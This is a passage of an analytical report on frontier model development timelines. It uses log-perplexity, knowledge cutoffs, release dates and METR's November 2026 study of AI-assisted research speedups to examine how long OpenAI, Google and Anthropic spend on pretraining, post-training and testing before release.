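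Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 gives a total error of 1,000 × 0.91 = 910. An equally good model using the new tokenizer would have the same total error but a log-perplexity of 910/950, or 0.96. A model that cut the total error by 5% would score 0.91, the same as GPT-4, and appear not to have improved.

If OpenAI made no correction, then, the tokenizer change could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the original file:

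$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}}$$

A text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer a developer uses, so companies could compare their models directly if they used the same test text. Microsoft could use OpenAI's test text only by special arrangement.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data. A few unusual files can have a large effect on a small sample. But every model is tested on the same files, so a file that is hard for all of them shifts the whole curve rather than creating a fall in one particular year.

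The age of the test code is another possible problem. GPT-4's training data contained little or nothing about programming tools released after its 2021 knowledge cutoff. If the test code uses those tools, newer models have an advantage that has little to do with better pretraining. But that advantage should also have helped GPT-5.2, which scored about the same as GPT-4.

A change in the training data is harder to rule out. Pachocki excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on, and the same reasoning applies to later models if OpenAI increased the share of code. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as an ordinary source of pretraining gains. OpenAI had a strong reason to add code because Anthropic was ahead in selling coding agents to businesses. More code would lower the error on OpenAI's test more than it would improve the model at other tasks. A second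 curve for ordinary prose would show how much of the fall in error is specific to code.

No model can reach zero, because some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. If it is at 0.5, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error, and if it is at 0.65, the drop removed 58%. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, and each small gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence. A future flat stretch could therefore have a different cause from the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

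OpenAI also published the plot to support Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until they can monitor their models better. 苏 reports that some critics suspect OpenAI of using shared limits to buy time. A steep curve does make the proposal look more urgent. But the plot also shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and Microsoft's willingness to report a score on the same test makes it less likely that the measure is meaningless.

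### Pretraining and new capabilities

Pachocki claims that pretraining creates a model's abilities and the later stages mainly draw them out. By his account, new abilities appeared as log-perplexity fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make good use of a written chain of thought, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. Once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics.

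His most detailed example is mathematics. OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models unsolved problems for more than a year. When they moved to a model at about 0.76, it started producing what Pachocki calls "groundbreaking results". In a single Slack conversation, answers appeared one after another to questions that some researchers had thought about for years. According to 苏, OpenAI hadn't trained the model on those problems.

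Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which score. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say what they will be. This makes his claim hard to test, because almost any new ability in that range would count as evidence for it.

Mowshowitz believes the account of the mathematics results but questions the cause. Log-perplexity fell while everything else about the models was improving, so the two could easily be correlated without one causing the other. OpenAI's series somewhat supports this doubt. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores, yet GPT-4.5 disappointed many users and GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ even more as products.

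Pachocki acknowledges that log-perplexity doesn't measure reasoning, and he answers that the older base models already had abilities that OpenAI only later learned to draw out. This is plausible, and GPT-4's chain-of-thought reasoning is a good example. But it means a better base model may take years to produce its full effect, so its arrival date is a poor predictor of when customers will notice a change.

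A more direct test would apply the same post-training to two base models, one at 0.82 and one at 0.76, and give both the same unsolved problems. The switch Pachocki describes was less controlled, because OpenAI was also improving its post-training throughout the year. His claim that better pretraining helped is well supported, but his stronger claim, that progress on this one measure is the main source of new abilities, rests on a handful of models and on hindsight about what each could do.

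Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similar jump as early as 2027. He concedes that the field depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but notes that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, described the resulting loop, in which clever ideas lower the number and models with a lower number are better at coming up with clever ideas. If this happens, OpenAI could train a better base model on the same chips in the same number of weeks, though testing each idea would still take chips and time.

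### New base models in the GPT-5 and GPT-6 series

*GPT-5.5 Released*, a post by Owen from a company that resells access to AI models, describes GPT-5.5 as the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. If this is correct, no version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a completely new base model.

| Release | Date | Evidence about the base model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Larger than earlier models |
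| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | August to December 2025 | Log-perplexity close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | Start of the improvement, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | Fully retrained, according to Owen; log-perplexity similar to GPT-4.5's |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | More recent data than GPT-5.5; Sol's log-perplexity close to 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Log-perplexity below 0.8, according to 苏 |
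| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Log-perplexity far below GPT-5.2's |

Owen's claim is hard to reconcile with the improvement at GPT-5.3. They could both be true if OpenAI continued pretraining an existing base model, as Reflection and Meta did with extra segments at the end of their runs. That would lower the error without a full retrain. GPT-5.3 Codex was also a coding model, so extra training on code would show up especially clearly on a test made of code. Or Owen may be wrong, since a reseller has no special knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI's measurements deserve more weight, but they can't distinguish a new network from an old one with more training.

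### From the end of "Spud" to GPT-5.5

One press report offers rare evidence about the time between the end of pretraining and release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud" and expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". The Information obtained the memo, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarised it.

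GPT-5.5 is the most likely match for Spud, because a newly pretrained model should reach customers as a release with a new base. This is an inference, since the report doesn't link the codename to a version number, and GPT-5.6 also seems to have had a new base model.

If Spud became GPT-5.5 and Altman's forecast was right, pretraining ended a few weeks before April 23. If "a few weeks" means three to six, it ended between March 12 and April 2.

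| Model | Days from the end of pretraining to release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 195–225 | documented |
| Llama 3.1 405B | at most 96 | inferred |
| Grok 3 | 38–47 | reported |
| Muse Spark | 98 | reported |
| GPT-5.5, if it was Spud | about 21–42 | inferred from a reported forecast |

The last row is the least certain because it relies on a plan rather than two known dates. The estimate of three to six weeks depends on OpenAI keeping to Altman's schedule, but not much on which release Spud became. The run may also have ended some days before he wrote the memo.

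Such a short period would still make sense. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on March 5, so it already had a recent post-training recipe, a working product and customers. With GPT-4, it had to develop much of this after pretraining. It could also have practised post-training on saved copies of Spud before the pretraining run ended, as Meta did with its largest Llama 3 model. But a few weeks is little time for reinforcement learning on a new base model. That stage alone took about four weeks for Beam, which is far smaller than a frontier model.

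Chips were still scarce after Spud's pretraining ended. The Decoder reports that OpenAI decided to shut down its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities. OpenAI must therefore have needed more capacity to post-train Spud, serve it to customers, or both. A faster pretraining run wouldn't have removed that need.

### Three releases in seven months

After GPT-5.5, the next model with signs of better pretraining was GPT-5.6, released 77 days later. GPT-6 Astra followed after 56 days and GPT-6.2 Astra after another 75. All three intervals are shorter than the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's pretraining took. If OpenAI still needed about three months for each run and started each model from scratch, some runs must have overlapped. Each run could have been shorter if OpenAI continued training from earlier base models or used larger clusters.

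GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were at least trained on different data, because their knowledge cutoffs are more than ten weeks apart. Astra came out 126 days after its cutoff of April 30. A 90-to-100-day pretraining run starting on that date would have left only 26 to 36 days for all post-training and testing. OpenAI also delayed some of that work over the summer for safety reasons. It more likely began pretraining before April 30 and added the newest text during the run.

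It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a new base model. It scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. On another test it scored 6.2 points higher with 22% fewer tokens. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%. A better base model could explain all of this, but post-training can also teach a model to reach an answer in fewer tokens, and a company can lower a price for commercial reasons.

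## Gemini: yearly generations and an unchanged knowledge cutoff

Google's version numbers have followed its base models more closely than OpenAI's have. According to Google, Gemini 3 was a new model, and the company built later Gemini 3 releases on it. Yet Gemini 3 has the same published knowledge cutoff, January 2025, as Gemini 2.5, which came out eight months earlier. Google has not published how long any stage of developing Gemini 2.5, 3 or 4 took, so any account of how it spent the time between them is inferred.

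### Yearly generations with smaller releases between

Google's whole-number Gemini generations came 10 to 12 months apart between December 2023 and September 2026. Google also releases intermediate versions. Gemini 2.5 came about three months after Gemini 2.0 and eight months before Gemini 3, according to InfoCom's *Νέο AI μοντέλο Gemini 3 από την Google* (2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro came 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

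In 2026 most of the new versions were Flash models, which are faster and cheaper than the Pro line. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's model descriptions, dates 3.5 Flash to May 19, 3.6 Flash to July 21, 3.7 Flash to August 13 and 3.8 Flash to September 2. The last two intervals are 23 and 20 days. Google could move this fast because it kept improving one model. It built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash and, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash.

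Google updated its largest models much less often. It announced Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, 2026, and the next model of that class, Gemini 4 Argon, 223 days later, on September 30.

### Training across several data centres

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, describes the first generation's training system in some detail. The models came in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google trained Ultra, the largest, in several data centres at once, using its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

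The chips were grouped into SuperPods of 4,096. Within a SuperPod, the chips split the model between them, which requires very fast connections. Different SuperPods worked on different training examples and combined their results at each step, so every copy of the model stayed identical. Combining results takes much less communication than splitting the model, and Google found its network fast enough to do it between data centres.

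Having several copies also made failures less costly. Instead of going back to the last version saved in storage, Google kept redundant copies in memory and restored the model from an intact one. It measured the effect as "goodput":

$$\text{goodput} = \frac{\text{time spent computing useful new steps}}{\text{elapsed time of the training job}}$$

Google reports that goodput, the share of a run's time spent on useful computation, rose from 85% to 97% for its largest training job. Unlike utilization, goodput doesn't depend on how fast the chips work. The improvement would shorten a run that needs 90 days of useful computation from 106 days to 93. Meta reported goodput of more than 90% for Llama 3.1 405B, and Reflection's figure for Beam was 77%.

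Google also kept a few 64-chip blocks free to replace failed ones and to allow maintenance during the run. Each SuperPod consists of 64 of these blocks, and an optical switch can change the connections between them in about ten seconds. Each spare block took 1.6% of a SuperPod's chips out of the training run, a small loss compared with long stops. Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two, about as often as Meta later recorded.

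Google gave a pretraining time only for Pro, which it trained in "a matter of weeks" with a fraction of Ultra's resources. It didn't publish the number of chips used for Ultra, so the run-length formula can't give an estimate for that run.

### What owning chips and data centres changes

xAI and OpenAI each built a very large site for training. Google could combine chips in several existing data centres, so it didn't have to wait for one site big enough for the whole run. New buildings can add to the same fleet as they open. This should make cluster build-out less likely to be the binding stage at Google, though a much larger model still needs more chips overall.

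But Google also uses its chips to serve its own products and rents them to cloud customers. *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026) covers chief executive Sundar Pichai's July 2026 comments on how the company allocates TPUs. Google's cloud business then had a backlog of $514 billion in orders. The company raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and said demand was still growing faster than its investment. Google therefore faces the same kind of choice as OpenAI, between training the next model and serving customers.

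Google can also prepare its own products while a model is still in training. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, said its teams work so closely that they have products ready to launch when the model is finished (Albergotti, 2025, *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*). Google began putting Gemini 3 into its app and search engine on the day it announced the model. OpenAI, by contrast, still had a waiting list for developers when it released GPT-4. Google's approach can shorten the time between the end of training and release, but the company hasn't said by how much.

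### The January 2025 cutoff

Google at first moved its cutoffs forward regularly, from November 2023 for Gemini 1.5 to June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5. It kept releasing models after that, but the cutoff stayed at January 2025. The table also includes Gemma 4, from Google's line of smaller models that anyone can download. Each gap starts on the last day of the cutoff month.

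| Model | Released | Knowledge cutoff | Gap in months | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | January 2025 | 9.6 | new model |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | January 2025 | 12.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | January 2025 | about 14 | new model |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | March 2026 for some subjects, January 2025 for others | 4.4 or 18.4 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

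Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" and credits part of its improvement to changes in the architecture. If this is accurate, Gemini 3 was a new network, and a reused base model can't explain why it has the same knowledge cutoff as Gemini 2.5.

A reused base does explain why the cutoff stayed the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the earlier card for its training data and limitations. The January 2025 cutoff for 3.1 Pro therefore comes from the earlier card. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 9.6 months after that cutoff and 3.1 Pro 12.6 months after it, so only the last three months went into turning 3 Pro into 3.1 Pro.

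That still leaves the 9.6 months between the January 2025 cutoff and Gemini 3 Pro's release. Google may have pretrained the model soon after the cutoff and then spent a long time on post-training. A 90-day pretraining run that began on February 1 would have ended at the start of May, leaving about 200 days for post-training and testing, about the same time OpenAI took with GPT-4. But the run could also have started in July and finished in October, and the cutoff doesn't show which schedule is right.

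Gemma 4 makes long post-training less convincing as the general explanation for the gap between data cutoff and release. Google released Gemma 4 five months after Gemini 3 Pro, and its public summary of the training data likewise says the model is not a modification of a prior one. Nvidia, which hosts a version with 31 billion parameters, says the pretraining data end in January 2025. If post-training alone explained the gap, Google would have spent more than a year on it for a fairly small model, or left a finished base model unused for much of that time. Google more likely pretrained new models on data it had already collected.

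Reusing a dataset would have saved work. Google would already have removed duplicates and filtered the text, and it could have compared a new architecture with an old one without also changing the data. The drawback is that the model knows less about recent events, but Google has let its models use web search since Gemini 2.0. Google hasn't confirmed any of this reasoning, and it may have changed the filters, the proportions or the amount of code while keeping the same end date.

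The cutoff doesn't apply to all the training data, either. The *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 family, says Google used publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data. Any data from those models must date from November 2025 or later, so some later models in the family were probably trained on data much newer than the January 2025 cutoff. The form has a field for the latest date on which Google collected training data. Google entered the knowledge cutoff and added that it "may periodically update" its models, so the latest collection date remains unclear.

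Google later showed that it could update a model's knowledge without starting a new generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives March 2026 as the model's cutoff. The next version's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), says that the model has newer information in some subjects, but that its knowledge of others may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. One would expect this if Google added recent material to an older base model. The same kind of update would also explain how Claude Opus 5 could have a published cutoff of May 2026 and still do no better than older models on a quiz about recent events, though Anthropic hasn't said that it updated the model this way.

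If Google's model card is right, the evidence rules out a reused Gemini 2.5 base for Gemini 3. Reused data best explain why Gemini 3 and Gemma 4 have the same cutoff, and a reused base explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's cutoff. Long post-training may have contributed in any of these cases.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google then developed Gemini 3.5 Pro but never released it to the public. Pichai had promised the model for June 2026. On July 22 it was still in testing with partners, according to The Straits Times' *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*, and by September 30 Google had dropped it. Partners had a working version in July, so pretraining wasn't what kept it from customers that month.

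The model was supposed to improve Google's position in coding and in agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Pichai admitted on the July 22 earnings call that Google needed to improve in coding. He also said the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" (The Decoder, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*, 2026).

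Gemini 3.5 Pro probably didn't have a new base model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* says 3.5 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Flash, and if Google developed 3.5 Pro the same way, the model started from the Gemini 3 base. More post-training may not have been enough to catch up with competitors who were moving to better bases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, so a model that would have been competitive in June could have looked weak a month later.

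Google hasn't explained the decision in those terms. Chief executive Demis Hassabis also stepped aside at its AI lab, DeepMind, and several leaders of the Gemini work left, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. The departures may have delayed the model or partly resulted from its delay.

The delay didn't lengthen the interval between whole-number generations. Argon came 10.4 months after Gemini 3 Pro, the shortest such interval for Gemini so far. But customers didn't get the half-step in between.

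### Gemini 4

On the same July call, Pichai said Google had "started our most ambitious pre-training run yet for Gemini 4". He didn't give a start date or name the model the run would produce, so it isn't clear whether it produced Argon, which Google announced 70 days after the call.

If the run started within a month before the call, Google had 70 to 100 days for pretraining, post-training and testing before it announced Argon. If the stages after pretraining took 38 to 47 days, as they did for Grok 3, that leaves 23 to 62 days for pretraining. That is short for Google's most ambitious run, although a large enough fleet could do it. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google previewed on October 28, fits the timeline more easily because the same assumptions leave 51 to 90 days for pretraining. Argon could have come from an earlier run, or Google could have started post-training on a saved copy of the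 model before the run ended.

If Argon came from a run that began around the time of the call, pretraining started roughly eight months into the 10.4 months between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon. The training run would then have taken only a small part of the interval, as it did with GPT-4.

Google first gave Argon to members of its Fairwind Program, which is for governments and trusted partners, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Google opened access more widely 13 days later. Newsbricks reported that Carbon also spent 13 days in restricted preview, which Google used to gather feedback and strengthen its protections. These previews account for little of the time between generations.

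Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists two more models, Hydrogen for fast everyday work and Neon for a balance of speed and depth. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and it replaced both Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released these models faster than Pichai had suggested in July, when he told investors to expect new ones "almost at a monthly cadence".

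Seven weeks is too short for four consecutive frontier-scale training runs, so Google may have pretrained several networks at once or made more than one of the four releases from the same base. Some of the differences between the models could come from post-training and settings. Carbon, for example, uses more tokens to explore a problem and check its work, while Google says Neon finishes tasks about three times faster. Either way, Google must have done much of the work on the later models before it announced Argon.

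## Claude: several releases from one base model, and finished models kept inside

Google's model cards often name the earlier model behind a new release. For Claude, outside tests and release dates, rather than a statement from Anthropic, suggest that several models released up to July 2026 came from one round of pretraining. Anthropic also finishes some models months before customers get them, if they ever do. By early November 2026, it had finished three models that it hadn't released.

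### Opus 3.5 and the age of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In his late-2024 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a cycle of months of pretraining, then post-training, then testing inside and outside the company. Anthropic was still planning its large Claude 3.5 Opus then, but never released it, and the next Opus was Opus 4, in May 2025. Willison describes a rumour that Anthropic had trained the large model and distilled it into Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its mid-sized model. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not trained Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reads this as also ruling out training data written by Opus 3.5. The denial covers only how Anthropic made Sonnet, not whether it ever finished Opus 3.5, so Opus 3.5 is poor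 evidence that the company was holding back a finished model.

The same essay says that Sonnet's training "was conducted 9-12 months ago". Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about seven months before the essay, and an improved version with the same name in October, about three months before it. Amodei didn't say which version he meant. If he was giving the date when training ended, the remark allows four quite different delays:

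| Version | Delay if training ended 9 months before the essay | Delay if it ended 12 months before |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | about 2 months | about 5 months |
| October 2024 | about 6 months | about 9 months |

Amodei may instead have meant that training took place throughout that period. Willison takes the remark to mean roughly January to April 2024, which would leave about two months before the June release. He also noticed that Sonnet's self-reported cutoff is April 2024, which surprised him because he expected it to fall at the start of training. Anthropic could have added newer text late in the run, as Reflection did with Beam. In that case, training can't have ended before April, so the five-month delay is too long for the June version. But a self-reported cutoff is weak evidence, and the April text could also have come from post-training.

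Judging by its cost, the run could easily have started and finished between January and April. Amodei put the cost at "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, and a GPU cost $2 an hour, Anthropic bought 10 to 25 million GPU-hours. On 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the run would have taken 25 to 64 days. The hourly price and the chip count are assumptions.

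If the June and October versions had the same base model, customers were already using it in June, and Anthropic spent at least part of the next four months improving it. The longer delays for the October version therefore don't show that Anthropic left a finished model unused. The two-month delay for the June version is the more useful figure, and it is much shorter than the 6.4 to 7.4 months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 after pretraining.

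### Releases from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 within 45 days, too quickly to have pretrained each one separately unless several runs overlapped. The blogger who quizzed the models on dated events had inferred that every Claude from Opus 4.7 onwards came from one pretraining run, with data ending in late December 2025.

If so, the main body of training data was almost seven months old when Opus 5 came out. Anthropic would have spent much of that time turning the results of one run into successive products.

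But these models probably aren't all the same network, because Anthropic sells Fable, Opus and Sonnet as separate tiers, with Fable at the top, and the tiers probably differ in size. Anthropic could have pretrained several networks on one dataset, or trained a large network and distilled it into smaller ones. The quiz results don't show which.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can save a lot of time. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next. In distillation, the larger model can supply a probability for every possible next token, or write whole answers for the smaller one to imitate. The smaller model gets more information from each example and usually needs less training than it would from scratch, but the larger model has to exist first. Fable 5 came out before Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5, so Anthropic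 didn't simply release the models from largest to smallest.

The blogger also suggested that a developer might post-train a saved copy from an unfinished pretraining run and release it once it beats the finished model from the previous run. Opus 4.7 could then come from an earlier point in the same run as Opus 5. If Anthropic mixed text of all dates throughout the run, both would show the same cutoff even though Opus 5 had much more training.

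A reader commenting under *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company announced in spring 2026 without a general release. If this guess is right, a large model can shape the models customers use without being generally released itself.

Anthropic's published cutoffs differ by several months between these models, which makes it less clear that they share a base model. Anthropic gives each model one cutoff for reliable knowledge and another for all training data, and from Opus 4.7 onwards the two dates are the same. The blogger wondered whether a new post-training technique made them match. Such a technique might also explain why Opus 5's later cutoff didn't show up in the quiz results.

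The evidence for a shared dataset is therefore fairly strong. A shared network is plausible for releases within one tier, such as Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but less plausible across tiers. If Anthropic finished pretraining before the first of these releases, then post-training, distillation and testing determined when the rest came out. Pretraining could still have affected those dates if the company trained several networks in parallel and the larger ones finished later.

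### What METR could see

The quiz could be used only on models that Anthropic sells. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic much more closely from August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its report on November 5.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the material. It included:

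- test scores for unreleased models
- the history of improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas of the company's work
- spending on AI agents over time
- staff numbers and records of who had contributed to which advances
- internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

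METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of the report, METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

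Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free usage and access to their models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

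Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to welcome evidence of fast progress. But METR also criticised the company, concluding that its public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into unclear data.

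### How much faster the models improved

METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The most precise public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared two rates:

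$$r = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic progressed about twice as fast as before. Claude 4 came 14.6 months after Claude 3. If Anthropic made all of the improvement between them at the old rate, an equal improvement at the new rate would take 7.7 months, or between 5.2 and 9.7 months across the confidence interval.

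Models can improve faster without new generations coming more often. The progress made in the five months between Fable 5 and November 9 went into versions 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5.

The estimate depends on which models it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR adds newer, unreleased models. thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which scores jumped once with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. A single better base model could produce such a jump, but a lasting increase in the rate requires each new model to add more, or to arrive sooner, than before. The unreleased models make the lasting increase more convincing, but outsiders can't test them.

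The starting date for the faster period matters too. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's earlier estimates, made around the announcement of Mythos Preview, in which progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on where the faster period began. The post also converts the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It gets 2.86 doublings in two months, from a starting point of about 12 hours:

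$$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87\ \text{hours}$$

This is a projection from one pair of models, and the second was exceptionally strong. METR's estimate covers about a year and several later models, so it is a better guide to the long-term rate.

METR also gave reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved less at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal rate afterwards look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical use.

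### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. That doesn't mean Anthropic could have made the same progress without more chips. If its training compute had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, compute could have contributed a great deal to progress in both periods without explaining why progress was faster in the second.

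METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae reports that METR considered this number very uncertain. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, progress without it would have been about 1.18 times the old rate. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although the researchers described "signs of life".

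In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected to a staff survey for similar reasons, including its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

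A simple calculation shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could shrink to a doubling for the company. Let *f* be the share of development time that staff spend on their own work. AI makes this work 12 times faster, while training runs and long experiments take as long as before:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + \dfrac{f}{12}}$$

If *f* is 55%, *S* is about 2, and computation goes from 45% of the total time to about 91%. Even if AI did the staff's share instantly, *S* would be only 2.2, because computation would still take as long as before. The 55% is only an example, since METR published no such split. But if AI keeps speeding up human work without shortening training runs, those runs will take up a growing share of the time needed for a new model.

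METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident that it had found them all. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't tell how close any of the limits might be.

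### Models 2, 3 and 4

METR's report also covers three unreleased models, under codenames that Anthropic supplied for the study. The Indian Express gives the months in which Anthropic finished training them. The last column shows the number of days from the end of training to the publication of METR's report, as a range because the exact day training ended isn't given.

| Model | Training completed | Days until November 5, 2026 |
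|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July | 97–127 |
| Model 3 | August to September | 36–96 |
| Model 4 | September to October | 5–65 |

Anthropic completed all three within about four months, and perhaps within five weeks, while also launching other models. It had finished Model 2 at least seven weeks before it released Opus 5.5 in late September. It could therefore finish models faster than it released them, and a quicker training run alone wouldn't have brought Model 2 to customers sooner.

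Anthropic may never have meant to sell all three. A model can be useful as an experiment or a source of training data for smaller models even if it costs too much to offer to the public. Anthropic may also have spent some of the waiting time on testing and safeguards.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which may be one of the three models, on November 9, four days after METR's report. If it was Model 4, it was released 9 to 69 days after training ended, and if it was Model 2, 101 to 131 days after. The codenames aren't enough to tell whether it was Model 4, Model 2 or a different model.

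"Training completed" also needn't mean that Anthropic had pretrained a new base model. It could have produced all three models by giving one base model successively more reinforcement learning. Three new pretraining runs of about three months each would have had to overlap to finish this close together. With enough chips, Anthropic could do that, but the evidence from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 suggests that it often makes several models from one pretraining run. The dates are therefore only weak evidence of how often Anthropic finishes a new base model, though they are good evidence of how often it finishes a trained one.

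Anthropic has kept some models unreleased since its early days. METR's report includes one called "Unreleased 2022", which predates the first public release of Claude in March 2023.

Models 2, 3 and 4, which the Indian Express describes as the systems behind the acceleration, may have helped to sustain it. They can't have started it, because it began in October 2025 and Anthropic didn't finish the first of them until July 2026. Anthropic's researchers can use a finished model even if customers don't have it, so delaying its release doesn't necessarily delay the next model.

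## Safety testing, government review and pauses in 2026

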